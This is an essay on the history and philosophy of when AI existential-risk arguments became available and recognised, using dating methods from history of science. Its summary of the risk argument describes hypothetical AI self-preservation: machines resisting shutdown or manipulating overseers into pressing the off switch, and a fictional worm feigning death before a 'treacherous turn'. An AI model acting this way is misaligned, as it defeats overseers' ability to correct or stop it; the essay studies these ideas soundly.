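# Why the reasons for AI safety concerns were recognised late, and how to date the delay

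## What it means to say a concern was recognised late

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. One branch deals with machines far more capable than people, which their makers might be unable to control. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls this branch AI existential safety and describes it as younger than AI research, itself a young field. The worry is much older than the branch. In a lecture that IBM issued as a research report in June 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, and thought the result might be Utopia or the "extermination of the human race".

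No research field took up the danger for decades. According to Burden et al., Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and research and funding grew quickly only after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By these dates, a field formed forty to fifty-five years after a warning. Why people were so slow depends on which claim they were slow to recognise and on what would have counted as recognising it.

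### The argument in four premises

The argument at issue goes roughly like this.

1. Machines may come to surpass people at most intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid the best engineers could design its own successor, and the successor could do the same again. Good's "explosion" is this loop, which later writers call an intelligence explosion. The premise doesn't strictly need the loop, since machines could also overtake people slowly.

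2. Their goals may differ from ours. What engineers specify can come apart from what they meant. Burden et al. give the example of a system with the task of solving world hunger that kills people when they become hungry. Greater intelligence would not repair the mistake if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

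3. Most goals reward survival and resources. Take a machine whose whole task is to make a million paperclips and then stop. It can never be perfectly certain of its count, so it does slightly better by counting again, and better still with more counting equipment, and it can do none of this if somebody switches it off halfway. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means.

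4. Correction may then fail. Suppose the engineers fit an off switch. They have to give the machine some value for the outcome in which they press it. Burden et al. summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues on what happens next. If the value is too low, the machine does better by resisting. If it is too high, the machine does better by behaving so that its overseers have to press the switch. If the engineers try to make the machine indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

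The claim about survival and resources is important because it explains why a machine with odd goals would come into conflict with people. Such a machine would have a use for things that people also need, and a reason to stop them from switching it off. Without that claim, the machine might be merely useless, like a calculator that gives wrong answers. In the closing pages of his lecture, Good says that machines may surpass people and that it will be important to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he doesn't explain why a machine with some unrelated aim would come into conflict with anyone.

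Three of the four premises are qualified with "may", so the conclusion is too. Someone who gives each premise a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together a chance of about 6 per cent. She thinks the argument probably fails somewhere, but she could also think that a 6 per cent chance of losing control of such machines is far too high to leave unexamined. Believing the conclusion is therefore different from thinking that the argument needs an answer, and the two can begin at different times.

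### The conditional claim and the urgent claim

People who discuss the danger of AI often treat two claims as one. The conditional claim is that if people build machines far more capable than themselves, those machines may be hard to control. The urgent claim is that such machines may come soon enough that work on the problem is needed now.

The premises about goals, survival and correction support the conditional claim, and they contain no dates. A person can assess them by reasoning alone, starting from the concept of a goal-directed machine. The urgent claim needs evidence about how fast the technology is moving and how far it has to go. Similarly, anyone who knows some physics can work out that a large asteroid impact would be a catastrophe, but whether to build a deflector this decade depends on what astronomers see.

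The two claims rest on different evidence, so the reasons for concern did not all become available in a single year. Good illustrates the difficulty because he also made a forecast. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if anyone managed it within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Counting from 1959, that gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He weighed the number of neurons in the human cortex against the speed he expected from electronic parts and the wastefulness of natural evolution. This was weak evidence for a forecast, and no such machine had been built by the end of the range.

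The failed forecast did not weaken the conditional claim, but it arguably weakened the urgent claim a good deal. Someone who had relied on guesses like Good's had less reason in 1990 to expect such machines soon than she thought she had in 1960. Evidence for urgency can weaken and later grow stronger again. One can also defend the urgent claim without a confident forecast, on the ground that nobody could rule out an early arrival and that the work might take a long time. People who disagree about how much weight this argument deserves will give dates decades apart for when the urgent claim became available, even if they agree on every historical fact.

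A researcher in 1990 who accepted the conditional claim but rejected the urgent one was therefore consistent, and may have been right about both.

### Reasons there are, reasons people have, reasons people act on

There is a separate literature on what counts as recognising a reason. In *Reasons for Action*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Maria Alvarez begins by distinguishing normative from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that favours doing something, while a motivating reason is one that a person actually acts on. In her example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but ministers may introduce it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The same reason can also be both, as when someone who needs iron eats more spinach for that reason (Alvarez 2008).

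Having a reason falls between there being a reason and acting on it. Mark Schroeder (2008) argues that what he calls the Factoring Account is false, for evidence as well as for reasons to act. On that account, having a reason is like having an opera ticket, in that the ticket exists and you possess it. If Schroeder is right, a person can, in a perfectly good sense, have a reason for a belief even though no such reason exists independently of her. Good's twenty-year estimate may be an example, since from his perspective it favoured expecting the machine soon, though the facts may not have. Errol Lord (2013) holds that possessing a reason consists partly in being in a position to know it, which requires more than the reason's existence but doesn't require anyone to have thought of it.

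With these distinctions one can define three dates.

- The availability date is the time from which someone could have worked a reason out from the concepts and evidence then at hand, whether or not anyone did.
- The recognition date is the time from which a named group (a research field, a government, a public) treated the reason as one that needs an answer.
- The acceptance date is the time at which a particular person came to believe the conclusion because of the reason.

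One of Alvarez's examples, a poisoned cake, can be extended to show all three. Someone poisons the cake at nine in the morning, and from then on there is a reason not to serve it. At noon the poisoner leaves the empty bottle on the kitchen counter, where anyone who walked in could work out what had happened, so the reason becomes available. At two a guest notices the bottle, works it out and stops eating, so she accepts the reason at two. At three the hosts stop serving the cake until somebody has tested it, though most of them still think the guest is fussing, so they have recognised the reason without accepting it.

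Whether the hosts were at fault for serving cake at one o'clock depends on what justifies an act. Objectivists about reasons hold that only the facts matter, so the hosts were wrong to serve it even at ten. Perspectivists hold that justification depends on what the agent knows and believes, and may excuse the hosts until three. This matters for the history because people often start by using "late" as a statement about dates and end up using it as a reproach. Even if the conditional claim was available in some year, the researchers of that year may not have done anything unreasonable.

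The availability date is also imprecise. Given unlimited time, a good enough thinker could work out almost any armchair argument from almost any starting point, so almost every such argument would count as available in antiquity. The definition is useful only if "could have worked out" means roughly that a competent person in the field could have done so in a few months with the ideas of the day. Even then, people will disagree about the date. Burden et al. say that twentieth-century writers speculated before the mathematical and technological breakthroughs that allowed others to make such ideas rigorous, and date the rigorous work, which used tools from decision theory, to the 2000s. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of expected utility in the 1940s, so the formal tools for making the case that a machine with almost any goal would gain from staying switched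 on arguably existed half a century before anyone used them for that.

### In what order the dates can fall

A reason has to be available before anyone can accept it or any group can recognise it, because working it out shows that it could be worked out. Otherwise, the dates can fall in any order. An individual can accept a reason decades before any group recognises it. A group can also recognise a reason before most of its members accept it, as the hosts did, or before any of its leaders do. For example, a government might set up an office to study a danger because an allied government has one, and its officials might come to believe in the danger only after reading the office's reports.

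People can believe the conclusion before any of the three dates. They feared that their creations would turn on them long before they had computers. Burden et al. cite Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, and treat the modern problem as a refinement of those fears. A reader of *Frankenstein* who concluded that artificial beings would one day destroy their makers held something close to the right belief, if the conclusion is right, without having any of the four premises that support it.

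Even coming across the premises later would not be enough for such a reader. Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan argue in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)* that believing something for a good reason takes more than believing it for a reason that happens to match a good one. The belief has to depend on the reason in the right way. Suppose a man has feared robots since he saw a film at the age of twelve. At forty he reads the argument about survival and resources and agrees with it, but he would have gone on fearing robots even if the argument had been bad. Forty is then not his acceptance date, and he may not have one. This is awkward for a historian, because letters and interviews usually record what someone believed, and much less often what the belief depended on.

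The reverse case, in which a person meets the reason but doesn't come to believe, is much more common. *Reasons for Belief and Normativity*, by Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, lists some of the ways this happens: she may have better reasons on the other side, be uninterested, or not be paying attention, or what she has been given reason to believe may be patently absurd. These are very different explanations for not coming to believe. A reader who put Good's lecture down because it sounded like science fiction may have been slow to recognise the concern, but one who had a strong objection was not.

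### Why a group's recognition is more than a count of believers

The obvious way to judge whether a field has recognised something is by whether most of its members believe it. Philosophers call this the summative account of group belief. Margaret Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued against it and proposed that a group believes what its members jointly accept. In a later formulation, which Ediovani Gaboardi (2025) quotes, people hold a collective belief when they are "jointly committed to believe as a body" that something is so, even if most of them don't believe it privately. A standard illustration, in The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know*, is a jury whose members have all heard damning hearsay. Each juror privately thinks the defendant guilty, but the jury, which has to ignore hearsay, justifiably believes him innocent.

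Gilbert holds that joint commitments create obligations. Line Andersen (2017) explains that scientists who are jointly committed to a belief are obliged not to question it, so the commitment slows change and outsiders have an important role. James Weatherall and Gilbert (2016) argue that such obligations can hinder new ideas and keep them from getting a fair hearing. If AI researchers in some decade were jointly committed to the view that dangerous machines belong in fiction, a paper on the subject would seem improper even if a third of them worried about it in private.

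It is uncertain whether any real research field works like this. Andersen draws on a history of a famous mathematical proof to reject Gilbert's explanation of why outsiders are effective. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) discusses the worry that what Gilbert describes is not genuine belief. Some philosophers go further and treat all talk of what a group believes as a manner of speaking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates this position with beliefs ascribed to the Federal Reserve. These doubts do not much weaken the idea of a recognition date, because the date depends on how a group treats a reason, which can be described by what editors, funders and officials do.

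Counting heads also fails to show whether researchers know that others share their concern. Mohammad Shokri proposes that a group believes something only if a sufficient majority believe it, given considerations that bear on the group, and also believe that the majority believes it. Suppose 600 of a field's 1,000 researchers worry about losing control of machines, but each thinks she is one of a handful. A head count finds a majority, yet nobody raises the subject at conferences or sets it as a thesis topic, and those who ignore it don't have to explain why. If a survey then reported the figure of 600, the field's behaviour could change within months, even though no researcher had learned anything new about machines.

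Alexander Bird's account of social knowledge gives published work a much larger role than private opinion. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks when a group can be said to know something, and he answers in terms of how the group functions. Avram Hiller and R. Wolfe Randall (2022) restate and defend his answer in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*. The group must produce statements, as scientists produce papers. It must have some mechanism, such as peer review, that makes those statements more likely to be true. And the statements must feed into action or further inquiry. The members need not make a joint commitment, and none of them needs to know the thing in question. On this view, the crew of a large naval ship can know its position even though each sailor on the radar team holds only one piece of the calculation.

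Bird illustrates the account with two imaginary scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery and dies without telling anyone, so she knew something that science did not. Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. According to Bird, science still knows it, because any scientist could look it up. Jennifer Lackey objects that the scientific community is merely in a position to know it, like someone with an unopened letter on her desk. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Mark Povich sides with Bird and compares the forgotten paper to a memory that a person has but isn't currently recalling.

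Good (1966) put the intelligence explosion into print in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. As in the case of Dr N., anyone could have found the argument, but accessibility is only part of what Bird requires for social knowledge. If nobody tested the claim and no later decision drew on it, it lacked both truth-filtering and a connection with action. It is also unclear whether the relevant scholars formed one group. Quentin Pharr raises that question about specialists within philosophy in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, and it is at least as pressing for an argument whose premises draw on computing, decision theory and moral philosophy. If those premises sit in separate fields whose members don't read one another, nobody is putting them together.

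Lackey's description of Dr N seems the more useful one for dating, whoever is right about the word "knows", because being in a position to know is close to what the availability date marks. A forgotten paper proves that a reason was available by the year of publication, but it gives very little evidence of when anyone recognised it.

Povich's reply to Lackey also distinguishes acting on knowledge from merely acting in accordance with it. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips to hold back a military rival, and thereby slow the building of powerful AI systems. This would fit the argument about control, but the argument would have played no part in the decision. To date a government's recognition of the argument, one needs evidence of a decision that the argument influenced: a minister who cites it, a budget line that makes no sense without it, or a refusal to act that comes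 with grounds. The refusal counts as much as the budget line, because a field has recognised an argument even if most people in it reject it, provided they feel that they have to say why.

### What "delay" takes for granted

The interval between the year the reasons for a concern became available and the year the concern was recognised can be found by subtraction. Calling that interval a delay adds the judgement that recognition should have come sooner. This judgement depends partly on how long checking should take, since even an excellent argument deserves a few years of attempts to refute it. It may also depend on a deadline. If machines far more capable than people were still a century away in 2014, a field that formed around then was early relative to their arrival, which is the measure that matters most, even if the reasons had been available for a long time.

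The largest assumption is that the reasons were good when they became available. Burden et al. don't grant this for the early period. They report that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed the prophets of runaway machine intelligence at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond, and they call his scepticism perfectly reasonable because the ideas lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. On that reading, a good version of the argument became available only with the formal work of the 2000s, or even later, so most of the forty-odd years after Good's lecture don't count as delay. They also question whether very intelligent machines would maximise expected utility, since people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously do so. A reader who found that doubt decisive would reject the usual defence of the premise about survival and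 resources.

Such a reader can still date the argument's spread, but would not call its recognition late. Historians can say when phrenology reached Edinburgh, who took it up and which societies debated it, without supposing that the doctors who rejected it were slow to see the truth. In the same way, someone who thinks that one of the four premises is false can agree with the argument's advocates about when it became available, who accepted it and when, and when each field and government began to answer it.

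## How historians date the uptake of an idea

Historians usually have to infer when a research field started to take an argument seriously, using records such as books, citations, letters and the founding papers of institutes. A record that accurately dates one stage of this uptake is often unreliable for dating the others.

### The earliest text

The simplest method is to look for the earliest text that states the idea, but this gives only the latest possible year for the availability date. The intellectual historian Tom Moynihan borrows a rule from palaeontology to explain why. Few animals fossilise, so the oldest known fossil of a species almost certainly doesn't come from its first member, and the youngest doesn't come from its last. Palaeontologists call this bias the Signor-Lipps effect. People write down few of their thoughts and libraries keep only some of what they write, so Moynihan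 is equally wary of treating the oldest surviving statement of an idea as the first. He still finds the record useful, because even a patchy set of fossils gives the rough order in which animals appeared, and he expects the rough order of ideas to hold as new texts are found.

The date given to an idea depends partly on how thoroughly people search for earlier mentions. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline up to 1993 of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. He dated the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 lecture. A reader soon pointed out in the comments that Good had hinted at it in 1951, which moves the date back eight years if the hint counts.

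Independent discoveries can narrow the gap between the first text and the availability date. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that two or more people make most scientific discoveries independently, and that many apparent exceptions occur because a second researcher stopped work on hearing that someone else had finished. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, most of which had two discoverers. If three people with no contact reach an idea within a couple of years of each other, its ingredients were probably in general circulation by then. A single statement decades before anyone else's is weaker evidence, since its author may have been exceptional.

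It is hard to show that people reached an idea independently. Muehlhauser hoped his timeline would help people predict how often others reach conclusions about AI risk by themselves, but a list of dated texts can't show that one author hadn't read another's work or heard about it from a friend.

It can also be hard to decide whether an old text states the idea. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner warned against what he called the mythology of doctrines, in which a historian with a finished doctrine in mind finds scattered remarks that resemble it in an early author, and credits him with holding or anticipating it. One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer in whom scholars had found a view on the separation of powers, though that doctrine took shape long after his death. As a test, Skinner proposed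 that an author cannot have meant something if he could never have been brought to accept it as a correct description of what he meant.

Some of the timeline's entries would probably fail. The entry for 1977 is *The Adolescence of P-1*, Thomas J. Ryan's novel about an intelligent computer worm. Muehlhauser writes that the worm develops "convergent instrumental subgoals" for survival and resources, and that it fakes its own death so it can later make a "treacherous turn" against people. He takes both ideas from Bostrom, citing a 2012 paper for one and a then unpublished book for the other. Ryan could presumably have agreed that his worm tries to stay alive and wants more computers. It is much less clear that he would have agreed to "convergent", because a story about one program doesn't show how agents with other goals would behave, especially when that program starts out by breaking into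 computers to spread.

The novel is still evidence that by 1977 somebody had imagined a program that hides its strength until it can win. A historian can describe that idea in words Ryan would have recognised, then say which parts of the later argument are missing. Readers of the timeline can't easily tell what is missing, because Bostrom's vocabulary implies that those parts are already there.

Timelines of first statements also leave out everyone who disagreed or had nothing to say. A commenter accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking by omitting the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody explicitly criticises a hypothesis before it becomes popular. Both may have had a point, in which case we can't tell from the lack of early rebuttals whether researchers had rejected the argument, agreed with it or never heard of it.

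### Discoveries that have no single date

Even a complete archive wouldn't always let historians settle on a year. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argues that the discovery of oxygen has no exact date.

The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen, but he published too late to affect how others discovered it. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and thought it was nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, possibly acting on a hint from Priestley, reported in the same year that it was just air in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the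 atmosphere. He still thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity", an idea chemists did not give up until after 1810.

Kuhn argues that a discoverer has to recognise both *that* something is there and *what* it is, which takes time when the thing is really new. He is willing to say that oxygen had not been discovered before 1774 and that it had been by 1777 or shortly afterwards, but any particular date in between is arbitrary. Crediting Priestley because he had the gas in a vessel would mean crediting everyone who had ever bottled air, while requiring a correct understanding of oxygen would move the discovery well into the nineteenth century. For X-rays, Kuhn gives a much shorter interval, from 8 November to 28 December 1895.

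The idea that machines might escape control seems to have the same structure. In 1959 I. J. Good recognised that this might happen, but without the premise about survival and resources he understood only part of what the problem was. The accurate way to date such an idea is to give an interval and say what marks each end.

Kuhn also describes how people can have the evidence in front of them and misread it. Priestley and Lavoisier both used a standard test for the goodness of air, in which they mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide and measured what remained over water. Ordinary air left one volume and oxygen left close to one, so they both identified the oxygen as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. The evidence was available in 1774 in the sense that one more measurement would have produced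 it, but all previous experience suggested that the measurement was pointless.

### Ahead of its time

Other discoveries are properly published and then go unused. People call them "ahead of their time", which may only mean that everyone ignored them. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent tried to define the idea more precisely in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He calls a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what the field generally accepts. By this criterion, a discovery can already be premature when it is published, before anyone has had time to ignore it.

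Stent's main case is Oswald Avery's demonstration in 1944 that DNA is the hereditary material. Geneticists discussed the finding but hardly built on it. Stent found that only one of the 20 essayists at a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics made more than a passing reference to Avery's work, and that essayist doubted whether Avery's material was pure DNA. The obstacle was that biochemists thought DNA repeated the same four units over and over, like starch, and so couldn't carry a message. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary with the source of the DNA. Two years later Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase infected bacteria with a virus and found that at least 80 per cent of the virus's DNA entered the bacteria and at least 80 per cent of its protein stayed outside. Within a few months geneticists were speculating about a genetic code.

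Joshua Lederberg disputed this account in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which he sent to *Scientific American* but the magazine did not publish. Eight years is also not a very long delay. *Scientific Dissent*, which discusses the fate of premature claims, treats the acceptance of DNA as quick compared with that of natural selection.

The contrast with Gregor Mendel is probably more useful for dating than the label. Hardly anyone mentioned Mendel's work on inheritance for 35 years, whereas many people mentioned Avery's work but did little with it for eight years. A historian who counted mentions would find a delay only for Mendel.

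Calling a claim premature also doesn't imply that it is true. Stent's example from the 1960s is a set of experiments that appeared to transfer memories by injecting tissue extracts from trained animals into untrained ones. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check the results, and Stent thought this reasonable because nothing then known about the brain could have connected them to the rest of the subject. He added that the results might not be true. UC Press, introducing *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later volume on his criterion, also says that Stent considered it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims.

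The chemist Michael Polanyi took this view of his own case. In 1914–16 he published a theory of how gases stick to solids. Leading authorities thought it ridiculous, and others rediscovered it only in the 1950s. As Stent quotes him, Polanyi didn't think this could have been avoided, since a science has to set aside evidence against its accepted picture in the hope that the evidence will turn out to be false or irrelevant. This policy does little harm when the subject is gases on solids, but it may do great harm when the neglected claim is a warning, because the first evidence that connects the claim to accepted knowledge could be the accident it warns of. So even if AI researchers in 1960 had no simple way to connect the programs of the day to Good's intelligence explosion, that would explain their silence but wouldn't show that they were right to be silent.

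### Citation curves and the beauty coefficient

Historians can count how many later works cite a published text each year. Bibliometricians (people who study publications statistically) call a paper a Sleeping Beauty if it goes almost unnoticed for a long time, its "sleep", and then suddenly attracts a lot of attention. How rare these papers are depends on the definition. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) requires an average of at least five citations a year over the five years after the sleep ends. By that standard, a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of waking up. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that after a deep sleep the chance also falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Readers at the time had no easy way to tell a neglected warning that later became influential from the many neglected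 papers that stayed neglected.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a single score, the beauty coefficient. Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives at age $t$, and let $t_m$ be the age at which its yearly citations peak. Draw a straight line $\ell_t$ from the citations in the year of publication up to the peak. The score adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year:

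$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}},\qquad \ell_t=\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0$$

$B$ is zero if citations rise in a straight line, negative if they rise early and then level off towards the peak, and very large if they stay near zero for decades and then shoot up. Dividing by $c_t$ means that citations during the sleep lower the score, and the $\max$ prevents division by zero. The awakening year is the year with the largest vertical gap between the paper's citations and the line.

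An invented paper, published in 1990, reaches its citation peak in 2000, when it is cited 20 times. A straight line from zero citations in 1990 to that peak rises by two citations a year.

| Age $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations $c_t$ (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Line $\ell_t$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
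| Gap $\ell_t-c_t$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Gap ÷ $\max\{1,c_t\}$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last row adds up to $B=42$. The largest gap is 12, at age 7, so the paper's awakening year is 1997, just before its citations rise sharply.

With so few citations, small changes have a large effect on the score. One more citation at age 6 would reduce that year's term from 11 to 5 and the score from 42 to 36. The result also depends on the last year counted. If the paper gets 40 citations in 2001, the peak moves to that year, the line gets steeper, the score nearly doubles to about 83, and the awakening year becomes 1998. The awakening year is therefore provisional for a text whose citations are still rising, as may well be true of early work on AI risk.

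Ke and colleagues computed the score for more than 22 million papers and found a continuous spread, with no natural break between sleepers and ordinary papers. The score can rank papers, but it doesn't settle which of them count as delayed. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identifies the same limitation: although the score has no parameters, the user still has to choose the cut-off. Ke and colleagues also warn that comparing papers from different disciplines or periods may be problematic, because citation habits differ.

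Their top 15 also shows that an awakening year can be a very bad guide to when a paper was recognised. The list gives an awakening year of 1994 for the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete. But Niels Bohr published a reply in 1935, and John Bell's theorem of 1964 started from the paper's argument. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points has an awakening year of 2002. By then statisticians had used the technique for decades under the name of principal component analysis, usually without citing Pearson.

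People may also cite a paper for something other than its main idea. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small group split up. Ke and colleagues report that it went essentially unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using the group's social network as a benchmark for their algorithms. These citations reflect the success of the dataset and are very weak evidence of when anyone came to accept Zachary's account of conflict. Likewise, a citation of Good's 1966 paper could refer to his forecast, his views on the brain or the danger, and somebody has to read the citing work to find out which.

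### Words, surveys, institutions and adoption

Historians can trace an idea by counting words, even when writers cite no source. Google's Ngram Viewer, for example, plots how often a phrase occurs each year in millions of digitised books. But a count misses writers who used a different term. A search for "carbon dioxide" won't find the most famous early paper on its effect on the climate, because Svante Arrhenius wrote about "carbonic acid". It is just as easy to include writers who use the same term for something else, since many people who write about "AI safety" mean that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians.

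Surveys come closest to measuring acceptance directly, because respondents say what they believe, but they are poor evidence of when acceptance happened. People rarely pay for a survey on a question until it is being actively debated, so the first survey tends to come after the most interesting changes in opinion. People who care about the subject may also be more likely to reply. Surveys of AI researchers have both problems, and small changes in the wording can also produce large changes in the answers.

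Institutions leave better records. A charter or grant letter is dated and shows that somebody thought the subject worth funding, but that person's view may not be the field's. A single donor can pay for an institute that most researchers regard as eccentric, and people sometimes found one precisely because existing departments won't accept them. Although the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 is good evidence of its founders' beliefs, it doesn't reliably show what AI researchers believed.

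Sociologists who study how innovations spread draw adoption curves, which plot the share of a population that has adopted something by each year. In a classic 1943 study, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked farmers in two Iowa communities when they had first heard of a new hybrid seed corn and when they had first planted it. The two dates were typically several years apart. A historian of AI safety would like similar data, but accepting an argument involves no act equivalent to planting. The historian has to choose a substitute, such as signing a statement or changing one's research topic, and some people who are convinced will do neither.

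The share of people who accept an idea can also fall, although adoption curves encourage the assumption that it only rises. *Scientific Dissent* describes how many biologists were enthusiastic about natural selection at first, but scepticism became widespread towards the end of the nineteenth century. Broad acceptance came only after biologists had combined the theory with genetics in the twentieth century. An adoption curve ending in 1870 would therefore look very different from one ending in 1900.

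### When individuals change their minds

The best evidence of when a single person accepted an idea is usually a document from the time. In 1772 Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy which, according to Kuhn, recorded that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. The note dates a belief that he made public much later. Such documents can also record indecision that a memoir would probably present as a decision. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in 1939 that uranium seemed to have turned into lighter elements, they wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products, but that as nuclear chemists they could not bring themselves to contradict all previous experience.

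Memoirs are better than letters at recording failures to appreciate an idea, because people seldom notice these failures at the time. Stent, for example, admits that he failed to appreciate Avery's discovery when he joined a leading group of virus researchers in 1948. But people write memoirs after they know how things turned out, and someone who began to worry about AI in 2015 may sincerely but wrongly remember having doubts in 2005.

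The physicist Max Planck thought that many scientists never change their minds, and that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested this on the reception of Darwin's theory, using opinions that scientists put in writing in the decade after 1859. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, reports that the study covered 78 scientists and that age had no influence on acceptance, though other summaries call the influence minor. The journal also mentions a study of geologists in which the older ones accepted plate tectonics earlier than the younger ones. Relying on written opinions leaves out scientists who never recorded one, and they may be the ones who were waiting to see what others would say.

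Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how a field changes when a leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared how publication changed in these subfields after the death with how it changed in 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. They matched the subfields on the journal, year, number of authors and citations of the eminent scientist's paper, and on the scientist's age.

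After a star scientist died, publications by their collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while those by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 per cent. After five years these outsiders had made up for the whole loss. They came mostly from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used money or editorial posts to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge them.

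These results are compatible. Azoulay and colleagues note that tests have found very little support for the claim that established scientists are slower to accept new ideas, but a field can still change after a leading scientist dies, because different people come in. The date a field recognises an idea can therefore move without any change in when its existing members accept it. But one can't simply apply the 8.6 per cent figure to AI. The study measures papers and grants, not beliefs, and covers ordinary research more than revolutions. Its subfields had published fewer than 80 articles on average by the time of the death, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that other sciences may behave differently.

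### Carbon dioxide as a comparison

Climate change is a useful test of these methods because a few people described the danger long before any government acted on it, and historians have studied the record carefully. The case for concern also divides into a conditional claim, that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, and an urgent claim, that people are adding it fast enough to matter soon.

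Arrhenius accepted the conditional claim in 1896 but never really held the urgent one. He calculated that year that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 5 to 6 °C. His main interest was in the ice ages, and he thought a large change would take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal. He later shortened this to centuries, but he welcomed the prospect of better weather.

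Even 1896 is too late as a first date. Around 1860, John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Eunice Foote had already reported in 1856 that a vessel of the gas grew hotter in sunlight than one of ordinary air, and she suggested that an atmosphere rich in it would have made the earth warmer. Her paper was in print, but historians of climate science mostly overlooked it until a retired geologist drew attention to it in 2011.

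In 1900 Knut Ångström published measurements suggesting that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make little difference. This objection was wrong because it neglected what happens in the thin upper layers of the atmosphere, but it persuaded most meteorologists for decades. Anyone who thinks a reason is available only once the field can answer the obvious objection to it would date even the conditional claim to the 1950s rather than 1896.

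The urgent claim needed evidence that carbon dioxide was rising. Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that it was, and that the rise explained much of the warming in records he had collected from weather stations around the world. His carbon dioxide figures came from scattered measurements made by different methods, and the meteorologists who discussed his paper were sceptical. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years the rise was hard to dispute. The urgent claim therefore became available in 1938 by a generous standard and around 1960 by a stricter one.

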